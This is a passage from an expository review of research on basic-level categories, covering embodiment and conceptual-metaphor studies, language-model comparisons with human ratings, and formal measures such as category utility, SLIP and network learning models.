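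They used a version of Rosch's task of matching names to pictures, in which people read the name instead of hearing it. To measure overlap in experience, they used ratings that other people had given to some 40,000 concepts. The raters scored each concept from 0 to 5 on 11 scales. Six covered ways of perceiving it (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body), and five covered acting on it with the foot, hand, head, mouth or torso. Each concept thus became a list of 11 numbers, or a vector, and van Hoef and colleagues calculated the distance between two concepts *u* and *v* from the angle θ between their vectors:

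distance(*u*, *v*) = 1 − cos θ

The distance is zero when two concepts have the same profile of ratings. It was 0.01 between *dog* and *animal* and 0.24 between *dog* and *spaghetti*.

They measured distance in language with the same formula, using vectors that recorded how often each word occurred within five words of every other word in 200 million words of British subtitles. Word patterns can reveal a good deal about meaning. In *What can language models tell us about human cognition*, Connell and Lynott (2024) give the example of "she has brown eyes" and "he has blue eyes", which link *brown* and *blue* because the two words occupy the same position. In the subtitles, *dog* was closer to *animal* (0.23) than to *spaghetti* (0.46).

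The researchers preregistered four studies, publishing their plans in advance. One study reanalysed another's data, so there were three groups of participants: 30 people in a laboratory, 25 who did the same task online, and 43 who did it online with new pictures. All three groups responded slowest after superordinate names, taking 84, 106 and 53 milliseconds longer, respectively, than after basic names. After subordinate names, they took 37, 36 and 32 milliseconds longer than after basic names.

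Van Hoef and colleagues then asked whether distances predicted performance better than the three levels did. They compared models using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. In the laboratory, sensorimotor distance predicted response times somewhat better than the levels did (Bayes factor 4.7), but the levels predicted accuracy much better than the two distances together (Bayes factor 165). The online repeat gave similar results. In the laboratory data, the levels and sensorimotor distance each accounted for only about 1% of the variation in response times.

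In these analyses, the researchers assumed that people silently name every picture of a dog "dog". This made the distance for the label "dog" zero by definition, while the distances for "animal" and "Labrador" were nearly always above zero. In the reanalysis, they assumed instead that people give less representative examples their specific names, so that a picture of a sailfish counts as "sailfish" and not "fish". Sensorimotor distance then did far better than the levels at predicting response times, though not accuracy. But the researchers had chosen the cut-off for "less representative" by trying ten values and keeping the one that best fitted those same response times, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

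The study with new pictures handled naming more convincingly by using the names people had actually given each picture. For one Labrador, 81% of the names were "dog" and 19% were "Labrador", so the linguistic distance from the label "dog" to that picture was 0.81 × 0 + 0.19 × 0.519, or about 0.099. With this change, the two distances together outperformed the levels by a factor of about 36,000 for response times and far more for accuracy. Response times rose by about 133 milliseconds from the smallest to the largest sensorimotor distance, and by about 96 milliseconds from the smallest to the largest linguistic distance.

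Van Hoef and colleagues tested whether language improved a model that already had sensorimotor distance, but not the reverse. However, the models with both measures estimated each one's effect with the other held constant. In the study with new pictures, sensorimotor distance had a clear effect on both speed and accuracy (p < 0.001 for each). In the laboratory study, its effect on accuracy was much weaker (p = 0.031). So the sensorimotor ratings add something to this measure of language, which counts neighbouring words, though they might add less to a richer one.

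It is also uncertain how much of that addition comes from the body. The ratings are people's judgements about words, not recordings of simulation as it happens. They measure how much a person uses the hands with a thing but not what the hands do, so they are far less detailed than the descriptions of movements that Rosch's students gave. Six of the 11 scales concern perception, so the result could come more from the senses than from the limbs.

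A bigger limitation in explaining why people favour one level is that even the best of these studies start their calculation from the names people prefer. If most people call a picture "dog", the distance from "dog" will be small, and the model will predict a fast response to that label. This may explain why people are quick to verify basic names, but not why they prefer those names.

### A model with and without the body

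Wingfield, van Hoef and Connell (2024), in *A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification*, avoided that assumption by building a computer model of the task. One part is a network of 40,000 words, with shorter links between words that occur together more often. The other places nearly 40,000 concepts in a space according to the 11 ratings. Nothing in the model marks any category as basic or superordinate.

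To simulate a trial, Wingfield and colleagues activate a category name such as "animal", and the activation spreads to nearby words and concepts and between the model's two parts. They then activate the specific object, such as *Labrador*, directly, because the model cannot process pictures. If the category name has already partly activated *Labrador*, its total activation is more likely to pass the threshold for a "yes". They compare only basic and superordinate names, because a subordinate name such as "Labrador" would activate the answer itself.

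They scored the model by how well it separated true pairs from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also ran each part of the model alone. They had adjusted the model's settings to fit human responses to the first set of items, then kept those settings for the second.

| Items | Sensorimotor part alone | Language part alone | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, basic | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
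| First set, superordinate | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second set, basic | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Second set, superordinate | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The complete model did better with basic names in both sets, as people do. It also made some of the mistakes people make, such as tending to accept a bottlenose dolphin as a fish. But the language part alone produced the basic-level advantage in both sets, while the sensorimotor part alone produced it only in the first. Wingfield and colleagues suspect that the sets differ because of the items used, since the second set paired categories with non-members more systematically.

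Adding the sensorimotor part lowered overall performance from 0.72 to 0.68 in the first set but raised it from 0.82 to 0.85 in the second. In this model, then, information about perception and action can improve categorisation, but the advantage of basic over superordinate names does not depend on it.

That doesn't show that the advantage would exist without bodies, because the word patterns come from people who have bodies and may reflect what those people perceive and do. The same applies to the language models that Feng and colleagues tested.

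## The claim that abstract concepts rest on bodily experience

A theory that builds concepts out of bodily experience has to explain how people think about things they can't touch, such as arguments or days of the week. Lakoff and Johnson argue that people reuse patterns they first learned by moving around, handling objects and seeing where things are. If they are right, having similar bodies gives people similar ideas of time, love and logic, as well as helping them agree on what counts as a chair. A creature with a very different body might find those ideas strange.

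### Containment

In *The Body in the Mind* (1987), Johnson used the term *image schema* for a recurring pattern of bodily experience, such as balance, support or up and down. Lakoff used the idea in his own book of the same year. An image schema is much less detailed than a mental picture of any one thing. The containment schema, for example, consists of an inside, an outside and the boundary between them. Babies experience containment with cups, cots, sleeves and their own mouths.

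The schema has a simple logic. A thing is either in a container or out of it. If the keys are in the bag and the bag is in the car, then the keys are in the car. More generally, if A is in B, whatever is in A is also in B.

Lakoff (1992), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, argued that people understand categories as containers and reason about them with the same logic. If a bag is in a car, anything in the bag is also in the car. On this view, people use that knowledge to conclude that Socrates is mortal, because he is in the category of men and that category is inside the category of mortals. They reason about chairs and furniture in the same way. People also talk about arguments as containers when they say that an argument has content, has holes in it or doesn't hold water.

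Only part of the logic of containers carries over to categories. Socrates can't be taken out of the category of men the way keys can be taken out of a bag. Lakoff therefore added the condition that a metaphor carries over only the structure that fits what the abstract domain already has. The condition is sensible, but it implies that categories have some structure before the metaphor applies. It is also unclear how much of the logic of containers depends on a human body, since it holds for any creature that can keep track of where things are, including one with no hands.

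The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler made image schemas central to her account of infancy. In *How to Build a Baby* (1992), she proposed that infants form these schemas by analysing what they perceive and redescribing it in a simpler, spatial form. In her account, infants get early notions of animacy and agency from the way things move, and of containment from things going in and out of other things. In one experiment from that period, infants of five and a half months seemed surprised when a container without a bottom appeared to hold something.

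In Mandler's account, infants learn mainly by watching. She thought they could learn about containment more easily by seeing milk go in and out of a cup than by feeling it enter their mouths. She later argued that the basic elements of image schemas are all spatial. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs objected in *Image Schemas in Conceptual Development* that this cuts concepts off from their bodily roots. He argued that schemas stay tied to perception and movement throughout life. If Mandler is right, forming the schemas requires some way of perceiving space but much less of the rest of the body. The schemas also do little to explain the basic level, because "living thing that moves by itself" is a far broader notion than *dog*.

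### From journeys to love

A conceptual metaphor is a mapping from one domain of experience, usually a more concrete one, to a more abstract one. It pairs elements of the first domain with elements of the second. Lakoff's main example is the mapping from journeys to love:

| Journey | Love |
|---|---|
| The travellers | The lovers |
| Their vehicle | Their relationship |
| The destination they share | The goals they share |
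| Obstacles on the way | Difficulties in the relationship |

Lakoff (2001) claimed that abstract concepts "import most of their inference structure" from concepts based directly on the senses and movement. Suppose a couple say that their relationship has hit a dead end. Travellers whose vehicle cannot go any farther can try to get it moving again, stay in it and get nowhere, or get out. In the same way, the couple can work on the relationship, carry on as they are, or separate. Lakoff thinks people actually reason about love this way, and that this is why they can understand a new phrase about love and motorways the first time they hear it.

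Much of the early evidence consisted of phrases like these, which are weak evidence about thought. A person may say "dead end" without thinking of roads, just as people say "manage", which goes back to the Latin for *hand*, without thinking of hands. The psychologist Gregory Murphy warned in 1996 that the argument can become circular if researchers infer metaphors in the mind from figures of speech and then use those metaphors to explain the same figures of speech. He suggested instead that people have separate concepts of love and journeys, and that similarities between the two give rise to the phrases.

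It can also be hard to say which mapping a phrase belongs to. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (2026), a computational study of metaphor, states that there is still no principled way to list the domains. "Roadblocks to net zero", for example, could come from a domain of paths or one of barriers.

Even if people think in metaphors, they may have learned them from speech rather than bodily experience. Casasanto, in *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts* (2009), notes that people stand tall when they are proud and slouch when they are dejected, so they might learn from their own posture to link *up* with *good*. But a child who hears about high shelves and high ideals could make the same link by analogy. In one earlier experiment, people were quicker to judge words such as "polite" and "rude" as positive or negative when the positive words were at the top of a screen and the negative ones at the bottom.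 Posture does not easily explain this result, because it is hard to think of one that goes with politeness. Casasanto adds that bodily experience may have produced such metaphors long ago, even if children now learn them from language. In that case, human bodies would still explain some of the agreement between people, but a learner without a body could acquire the same metaphors by listening.

### Time in front and behind

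English speakers describe time as movement, saying either that they are approaching the holidays or that the holidays are approaching. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Lera Boroditsky first asked students questions about pictures of either a person moving towards an object or objects moving towards a person. The students then read that next Wednesday's meeting had been moved forward two days, and gave the new day. It is Friday for someone who imagines moving through time, and Monday for someone who imagines time coming towards them. About seven in ten gave the day that matched their pictures. However, "forward" is itself a spatial word, so the pictures may only have influenced how the students read it.

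Casasanto and Boroditsky avoided this problem in 2008 by asking people to reproduce either the length of a line on a screen or the time it stayed there. Longer lines seemed to last longer, but the time a line lasted did not affect its apparent length. We would expect this if people understand time through space and not the reverse. But in 2015 Zhenguang Cai and Louise Connell found the opposite pattern when people judged the length of a stick by touch alone. Whichever quantity people perceive more precisely may influence the other.

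Another well-known finding has replicated poorly. Mandarin often uses words for up and down to talk about earlier and later, and in 2001 Boroditsky reported that Mandarin speakers tend to think of time as vertical even when using English. In 2007 two teams of researchers failed to reproduce key results, one of them in six attempts. Boroditsky and colleagues later reported a similar difference between Mandarin and English speakers with another task.

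Cultures also differ in the direction they imagine time running. As Casasanto notes, English speakers tend to imagine it running from left to right and Arabic speakers from right to left, matching the direction in which they write. Aymara, a language of the Andes, reverses the English pattern of placing the future in front and the past behind. Its word *nayra* means "eye" or "front" and also refers to the past, while *qhipa* means "behind" and also refers to the future. Rafael Núñez and Eve Sweetser reported in 2006 that older speakers in northern Chile gestured forwards when they talked about the past and backwards when they talked about the future. Younger people who were fluent in Spanish tended to gesture the other way.

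Núñez and Sweetser still explain the Aymara pattern by bodily experience. People can see what is in front of them, and they know the past but not the future, so Aymara speakers place the past in front. English speakers seem to draw instead on the experience of walking towards what comes next. Both groups see and walk in the same way, so bodily experience supports at least two ways of picturing time and does not determine which one a community will use.

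### Left-handers and right-handers

Casasanto looked for a case in which people's bodies differ but their language does not. English idioms such as "my right-hand man" and "two left feet" link *right* with *good* and *left* with *bad*. If people learn this link from language, left-handers should make it too, but if they learn it from how easily they act on each side, left-handers should reverse it.

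In the first experiment, 104 students read about a cartoon character who loved zebras and hated pandas, or the other way round. There was a box on the character's left and another on its right, and students drew the animal it loved in the box they thought best represented good things and the other animal in the remaining box. Of the 19 left-handers, 74% put the loved animal on the left, and of the 85 right-handers, 67% put it on the right. The odds of putting it on the right were 5.7 times as high for right-handers as for left-handers. Another 115 students had one box above the character and one below, and more than 80% of both left-handers and right-handers put the loved animal on top.

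The result was similar for 100 Dutch students, only one of whom guessed that the experiment was about handedness. It also held when 87 people answered aloud, although only seven were left-handed. In a fourth experiment, people chose which of two alien creatures looked more honest, happy, attractive or intelligent. Among those who favoured one side overall, 65% of left-handers favoured the left, but only 54% of right-handers favoured the right.

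In *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries. 58% of left-handers and 61% of right-handers put the good animal on their dominant side, and the odds ratio fell to 2.18. The effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared. They also concluded that individual experience, not culture, determines the association. Their evidence for that is weaker, because they had only 154 left-handers. In four countries most left-handers chose the right, and in Iran most right-handers chose the left.

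Evidence also suggests that using the hands causes the association. Casasanto and Chrysikou (2011), in *When left is "Right"*, found that right-handers who had lost the use of their right hand after a stroke linked *good* with *left*. They then had healthy right-handers handle dominoes while wearing a glove on one hand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Your Values Right or Left?*, after about 12 minutes of this, two-thirds of those who wore the glove on their right hand put the good animal on the left.

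Language cannot easily explain these results, since its expressions link goodness with the right. Casasanto takes the results as evidence that even very abstract ideas have a basis in perception and movement. But a left-hander who puts the good animal on the left does not seem to mean anything different by "good", and nothing in these experiments suggests that wearing a glove changes what a person thinks honesty is. People seem to associate a side with goodness rather than need that association to understand goodness. Left- and right-handers can agree about what is good while linking it with opposite sides, so at least some agreement on abstract concepts does not depend on sharing the bodily association.

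### Schemas and metaphors in language models

Researchers can use language models to test how much people could learn about these schemas from speech alone. Wicke and Wachowiak (2024), in *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*, gave several models the same questions that psychologists had asked people. In one of the original studies, 27 students rated how strongly 32 phrases containing "stand" related to each of five schemas, including balance and verticality. GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the students', compared with 0.28 for a small Llama 2 model. The students gave the phrase about a clock standing on a mantelpiece about 4.5 out of 7 for balance, while GPT-4 gave it the lowest possible score. GPT-4 gave it a 4 when the prompt also included a second phrase for comparison, so some of the mismatch came from how the researchers asked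 the question.

Metaphors for time give a similar result. In *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025), people rated verbs such as "drag" and "creep" less positively when the verbs described time than when they described physical movement. The average drop was 0.95 points for people and 0.86 for an AI system. In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) asked four models to rate how close events were to a "now" that the researchers kept changing. The ratings were highest at that "now" and fell off over about 50 years in either direction. But the models could have produced these ratings by comparing dates, without using any spatial idea of time.

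If metaphors depend on bodily experience, models might do worse with the more physical ones. In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of how familiar metaphors were. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for metaphors about psychological qualities, such as "parents are shields", and at 0.60 for those about physical ones, such as "some singers are nightingales". They attribute the gap to the model's lack of perceptual experience. But there were only 62 metaphors of each kind, so chance could explain some of the gap. GPT-4o also did better with metaphors of motion (0.71) than with metaphors of sound (0.56), so the amount of bodily movement involved is not a good guide to how closely its ratings match people's.

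In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) searched language models for patterns of internal activity that separated literal sentences such as "the coffee is warm" from metaphorical ones such as "the welcome is warm". They then altered the activity to see whether the model's classification changed. In one Llama model, a pattern learned from eight domains together switched 91% of the test classifications for metaphors of depth, compared with 34% for a pattern learned from depth alone. The general pattern had more training examples, but in another model it still did at least as well in six of the eight domains when Li and colleagues used the same number of examples for both kinds of pattern. So these models have a fairly general way of marking language as metaphorical. The experiment did not test whether they use what they have learned about physical warmth to interpret "a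 warm welcome".

Models can also pick up biases that come from human bodies. *ENACT* (2025) tested how well vision-language models (networks trained on images and text) follow actions seen from a first-person view, and the models favoured right-handed actions. They have no hands, so the preference presumably comes from their training data, in which most people are right-handed. Left-handers, by contrast, link *good* with *left* even though the idioms they hear link it with *right*, which suggests they learn this from using their own hands.

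## The view that regularities in the world set the level

The rival to the embodiment account starts from the fact that some attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers nearly always have wings and a beak, and none have gills, so someone who sees feathers can guess many other attributes. Rosch and colleagues argued that basic categories capture these clusters best. If any learner can find the clusters, one with a different body, or no body, should also favour the middle level.

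To test this idea, psychologists needed a formula that takes a list of things and their attributes and returns the best level. They have proposed several, each meant to fix a fault in an earlier one.

### From cue validity to category utility

Rosch and colleagues' own measure was cue validity, the probability P(*c*|*f*) that a thing belongs to category *c* given that it has attribute *f*. Rosch and Mervis (1975) had already used the idea in *Family Resemblances* to explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

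Imagine an island with 100 animals, of which 20 are birds and 5 of those are robins. All the robins can fly, as can 18 of the 20 birds, and the only other fliers are two bats. For the attribute "can fly", the main measures give these scores:

| Measure | Robin | Bird | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue validity, P(*c*\|*f*) | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Category validity, P(*f*\|*c*) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
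| Product of the two | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Category utility | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

Cue validity is higher for *animal* than for *bird*. Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that, as long as cue validity is a true probability, it cannot be higher for a category than for a larger one that contains it. Every bird is an animal, so a flying thing is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird.

Category validity is the reverse probability, the chance that a member of the category has the attribute. It has the opposite fault of usually favouring the narrowest category available, because members of narrow categories vary less.

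In 1983 Gregory Jones multiplied the two probabilities. The product is high only if the attribute is common inside the category and rare outside it, and on the island *bird* has by far the highest product. To choose a level, Jones assigned each attribute to whichever category in the chain robin–bird–animal had the highest product for it. A category's *feature-possession score* is the number of attributes assigned to it. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, objected that Jones had given no reason for multiplying the probabilities rather than combining them some other way. They also saw no reason to count each attribute towards only one category.

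Their own measure, category utility, first appeared in Gluck and Corter (1985), *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*. It starts from a guessing game. Suppose a player has to guess whether an unseen thing has attribute *f*, and knows only how common *f* is. Experiments on guessing suggest that people match their guesses to the odds, so the player says "yes" with probability P(*f*). The thing has the attribute with the same probability, so the player correctly guesses that it is present P(*f*)² of the time. If someone first tells the player that the thing belongs to category *c*, this rises or falls to P(*f*|*c*)². Category utility is the improvement, added up over all the attributes and weighted by how often the category comes up:

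CU(*c*) = P(*c*) × Σ [P(*f*|*c*)² − P(*f*)²]

The subtraction removes credit for attributes that everything has. All tabloids use black ink, for example, but other newspapers do too, so the ink is no reason to have a category of tabloids. The weight P(*c*) lowers the scores of very small categories. To compare levels, one averages the scores of the categories at each level.

Gluck and Corter also developed a version that uses information theory to measure how much uncertainty a category name removes. The two versions nearly always rank categories in the same order.

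The guessing game gives a reason for having categories that refers to needs but not to the body. An animal looking for food has to know whether a plant is poisonous, sweet or tough. Corter and Gluck counted all attributes equally because a person's needs change over time, so almost any attribute may matter eventually. They noted that it would be easy to weight some attributes more heavily. A creature with different needs could then get a different answer from the same formula.

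### How well the measures predict what people do

Corter and Gluck first tried the measures on everyday categories. They used three of the attribute lists that Rosch's students wrote and her judges corrected, which Tversky and Hemenway had published. The table gives the average scores at each level.

| Hierarchy | Category utility: subordinate | basic | superordinate | Feature-possession: subordinate | basic | superordinate |
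|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0 | 0.33 | 5.00 | 15.67 |
| Fruit | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 18.33 |
| Furniture | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.75 | 6.67 | 16.58 |

Category utility was highest at the basic level for all nine basic categories, while Jones's measure was always highest for the superordinate. But the comparison was biased against the superordinates, because Corter and Gluck calculated how common each attribute was among fruit alone. Learning that something was a fruit therefore could not improve anyone's guesses about its attributes, so the category utility of "fruit" had to be zero.

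They then added an imaginary second superordinate category that had no attributes in common with the first. Category utility now identified only five of the nine basic categories. It was still highest for *chair*, *table* and *lamp*, but it was higher for *fruit* than for *apple*, *peach* and *grapes*. When they gave the imaginary category two of fruit's attributes, *apple* and *peach* again scored higher than *fruit*. So the level with the highest category utility depends on what else is in the population, and nobody knows which population people have in mind when they name an apple.

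Experiments with invented categories avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which objects exist. In 1983 Joachim Hoffmann and Ziessler taught three groups of people nonsense names for schematic drawings. Each group learned a set of eight drawings arranged in three levels, and the sets differed in how the outlines, inner symbols and lower edges were distributed. People were fastest at the top level with one set, at the middle level with another and at the bottom level with the third. Category utility correctly predicted the fastest level for two of the sets but gave a tie between the top and middle levels for the other. A variant of the measure also counts what people learn from being told that something is *not* in the category, and it predicted the order of all three levels in every set.

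This is probably the best evidence for the view. The three groups had the same kind of body and only looked at the drawings and named them, yet the favoured level changed with the distribution of attributes. Such regularities are therefore enough to give one level an advantage, though they may not be the only cause outside the laboratory, where things that look alike also require similar movements.

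In another experiment, Murphy and Edward Smith taught people to categorize 16 drawings of fictitious tools. People took 678 milliseconds to confirm that a drawing belonged to a middle-level category, 723 for the level below and 879 for the level above. Category utility was highest for the middle level (0.47), so it correctly predicted where people would be fastest. But it was almost the same for the levels below (0.30) and above (0.31), so it did not predict that people would be much slower at the upper one.

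### Counting the checks

Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns concentrated on speed. Someone looking for a pink Porsche in a car park that also holds a pink Toyota and a lime-green Porsche has to check both colour and shape. In *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (2000), they proposed that the time it takes to place a thing in a category depends on how many such checks it needs and how easy each one is. They called the model SLIP, for "strategy length and internal practicability", and also because it assumes that attention sometimes slips to a random feature. When all the checks are equally easy, the average number of attempts is

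*t* = *n* ÷ ψ

where *n* is the number of checks and ψ is the chance that a single attempt completes one.

In their first experiment, 20 students learned invented categories of objects, each a chain of four solid shapes. The shape that identified a category could be in either of two places, so a guess about where to look was right half the time. The model assumes that attention slips on half of all attempts, and that the learner still looks at the right shape in a quarter of those slips. The probability that an attempt succeeds is therefore ψ = ½ × (½ + ½ × ¼) = 0.3125, which means an average of 3.2 attempts for a category that needs one check and 6.4 for a category that needs two.

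For half of the students, the broad categories needed one check and the narrow ones two. These students took 896 milliseconds to confirm a broad category and 1,256 for a narrow one. For the others, the narrow categories needed only one check and were faster to confirm, at 948 milliseconds compared with 1,240 for the broad ones. Category utility wrongly predicted that both groups would be faster with the broad categories. Over three experiments, SLIP predicted all seven patterns of results, category utility predicted four, and Jones's measure did about as well as category utility.

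Gosselin and Schyns designed these experiments to vary the quantities in their model. The students memorised a definition of each category and picked it out from a list before every object appeared, so the times measure how fast people apply a rule they already know. In ordinary life, people learn *dog* without a definition. The researchers also reported that SLIP did better than rival models on 22 earlier experiments, but they warned that this set is biased. A model that always predicted the middle level to be fastest, then the top, then the bottom would be right 58% of the time without using any information about the categories.

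SLIP and category utility may measure different things, since a category can be useful even if applying it takes two checks.

### What a simple network learns first

All these measures score categories that already exist. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out which distinctions a learner would pick up, and in what order. Their learner is a deep linear network, which passes signals through two layers of adjustable connections and leaves out the more complicated steps used in most neural networks. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as moving and flying. It adjusts its connections slightly after each error. The network is simple enough that the researchers could calculate its whole course of learning exactly.

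The items and their properties form a table. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into separate distinctions, such as animals versus plants, each of which links a set of items to the properties that go with them. Each distinction has a strength, its singular value *s*, which is larger the more of the table it accounts for. If the connections start out very weak, the time the network takes to learn a distinction is about

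*t* = (τ ÷ *s*) × ln(*s* ÷ ε)

where τ reflects the overall speed of learning and ε is the small initial strength. A distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. Given a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the network first separates animals from plants, and only later birds from fish and trees from flowers.

Many psychologists think infants also learn broad distinctions first. But this order favours the superordinate level over the basic one. Saxe and colleagues showed that the broadest distinction is always the strongest in data where properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change at random. They suggest that this is compatible with the basic-level advantage in naming because naming studies usually involve older people. That may be so, but it doesn't explain the advantage.

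They found that the middle level can win if its categories have opposing properties. In their model, the square of a distinction's strength is proportional to

(an item's total similarity to the members of its own category) − (its total similarity to the members of one neighbouring category)

Similarity here is negative when two items disagree on more properties than they agree on. If chairs and tables disagree in this way, the distinction between them strengthens and the one between furniture and everything else weakens. For a regular tree, the formula implies that the middle level is strongest only if chairs are less similar to tables than to things outside furniture, such as dogs. This counterintuitive pattern could occur if chairs and tables have opposite values on many properties that do not apply to dogs and so count as zero. Saxe and colleagues constructed examples of this pattern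 but did not check whether real categories have it.

Their analysis does help with an older difficulty. To know which attributes matter for a category, it seems that one must already know its members, and to know its members, one must know which attributes matter. The network learns both together. Suppose a category contains *K*ₒ of the *N*ₒ items in the data and has *K*ₓ of the *N*ₓ properties. Its members have each of these properties with probability *p*, and the probability everywhere else is *q*. The researchers defined the category's coherence as

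*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² ÷ *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*ₓ ÷ √(*N*ₒ*N*ₓ)

In large tables, the network recovers the category at least partly if *C* is above 1 and not at all if *C* is below 1. If the first factor equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26 in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. The network can therefore find the category from the table of properties, without anyone telling it which things are birds.

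### Category learning rebuilt on information

In 1987 the computer scientist Doug Fisher built category utility into a learning program called Cobweb. The program receives objects one at a time and sorts each one down a tree of categories. At every branch, it can add the object to an existing category, create a new one, merge two categories or split one, and it chooses the option with the highest category utility. The user does not set the number of categories or levels in advance.

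MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, used a new version of Cobweb to test a general theory of human category learning. They assume that people learn the categories that have the greatest mutual information with the features of things. If *X* stands for an object's features, *C* for its category and *H* for uncertainty, mutual information is

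*I*(*X*; *C*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*)

or the uncertainty about the features that the category removes.

They tested the program on three sets of classic laboratory results. In a 1977 experiment, people learned to assign fictional individuals to one of two clubs by age, education and marital status. Like the human participants, the program did best on the most typical member of each club, although that member had not appeared in training. In a 1978 experiment with geometric figures, the program's ranking of the figures correlated at 0.95 with people's confidence ratings, compared with 0.91 for an influential earlier theory. The program could also reproduce the way people first misclassify exceptions and later learn them, but only for some values of a parameter that the researchers adjusted. These results support the idea that people learn categories that predict features, but none of the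 experiments tested which level of a taxonomy people prefer.

Mutual information cannot select a middle level by itself, because dividing a category more finely never reduces the information it gives about its members. Narrow categories must be penalized in some other way, which category utility does by averaging across categories. Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026), in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, suggest that limited experience can also penalize them. A very narrow category fits the examples it came from but predicts new ones badly, while a very broad one gives only vague predictions, so a level in between works best for new examples.

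They trained Cobweb and a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, on small images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Neither system has a body or was given any words. In the diffusion model, adding noise blurs together images that differ only in detail, so each amount of noise corresponds to a level of generality. For both systems and both sets of images, the categories were most informative at an intermediate level.

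Wang and colleagues say that these categories align with the ones people treat as basic, but the match is loose. At its best level, Cobweb had 93 categories for ten digits and 64 for ten kinds of clothing, and the diffusion model had even more. People would presumably use names such as "shirt" or "bag" for most of the clothing, so the systems' middle level was several times finer than the level of those names. The researchers compared the two systems with each other and did not test people.

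### The same objects with different attributes

A small example shows how much depends on the table of attributes. Two chairs, two tables, two dogs and two cats form two groups of four (furniture and animals), and each group contains two pairs. Suppose a learner registers ten attributes of these objects. One has a different value for each group, eight have a different value for each pair, and one has a different value for each object.

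Fisher's form of category utility gives the average gain in correct guesses per category. For *n* categories *C*ₖ and attribute values *v*, it is

CU = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σₖ P(*C*ₖ) × [Σ P(*v*|*C*ₖ)² − Σ P(*v*)²]

With no information, someone who guesses each value as often as it occurs will on average be right about the group attribute half the time, each pair attribute a quarter of the time and the individual attribute an eighth of the time, for a total of 2.625 correct guesses out of ten. After hearing "chair", the guesser gets the group attribute and all eight pair attributes right, and the individual attribute half the time, for a total of 9.5. The gain is 6.875, which divided by the four categories at that level gives 1.72. Hearing "furniture" raises the total only to 5.25, and the gain of 2.625 divided by two categories is 1.31. Hearing the name of the exact individual makes all ten guesses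 correct, but the gain of 7.375 is divided by eight names, which gives 0.92.

Now suppose another learner meets the same eight objects but registers eight attributes that mark the groups and only one that marks the pairs.

| Attributes the learner registers | Groups | Pairs | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for groups, 8 for pairs, 1 for individuals | 1.31 | 1.72 | 0.92 |
| 8 for groups, 1 for pairs, 1 for individuals | 2.19 | 1.28 | 0.70 |

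The first learner does best with *chair* and *dog*, and the second with *furniture* and *animal*, though neither is mistaken. The choice of formula also matters. If each attribute value counts as a separate property, Saxe and colleagues' network would learn the groups first from either list.

So these measures can identify a level only after someone has supplied the attributes. In the everyday hierarchies that Corter and Gluck analysed, the attributes came from American students, who listed things like "you eat it" for fruit. Rosch came to doubt that such attributes exist independently of people. Changing even one attribute can change the groupings. When Saxe and colleagues added a single property that the canary and the rose shared, such as bright colour, the finer distinctions now grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, although the salmon and the oak had not changed.

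Learning directly from images reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. In *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find a tree of categories in unlabelled photographs, and showed that its training approximately maximises category utility. But photographs of ships and birds often have the same blue background. To keep the network from grouping photographs by such similarities, the researchers also trained it to treat altered copies of a photograph as the same, so in effect they chose some of the differences it would ignore. The network found sensible groups of horses and cars, but one of its car categories included silhouettes of ostriches.

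Defenders can reply that real things have far more than ten attributes, and that almost any learner can detect many of them. Chairs differ from tables in outline, parts, proportions, weight and the way they tip over. Because these differences occur together, a learner can miss most of them and still find the same categories. In the first list above, one can delete any six of the eight pair attributes and the pairs are still the best grouping. A similar idea underlies the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different learners in the same world settle on the same high-level concepts.

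The reply works well if a creature misses attributes more or less at random, but less well if its senses or needs exclude most of the attributes that mark one level, as they might for the mouse-sized animal that uses all furniture as shelter.

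## Parts as the link between how a thing looks and what it is for

The psychologists Tversky and Hemenway (1984) argued in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* that things that look alike also call for the same movements because both the look and the movements depend on an object's parts. Knowing that attributes occur together does not explain this link. The seat of a chair, for example, is a visible flat, squarish surface, and it is also what people sit on. Their account partly supports each side of the argument about the body, because the parts belong to the object but many of them suit a human user.

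Most attributes other than parts describe either how a thing looks, such as "red" for an apple, or what it is for, such as "used for fixing" for a tool. "Handle" describes both, because it names a long, thin, hand-sized piece that people hold.

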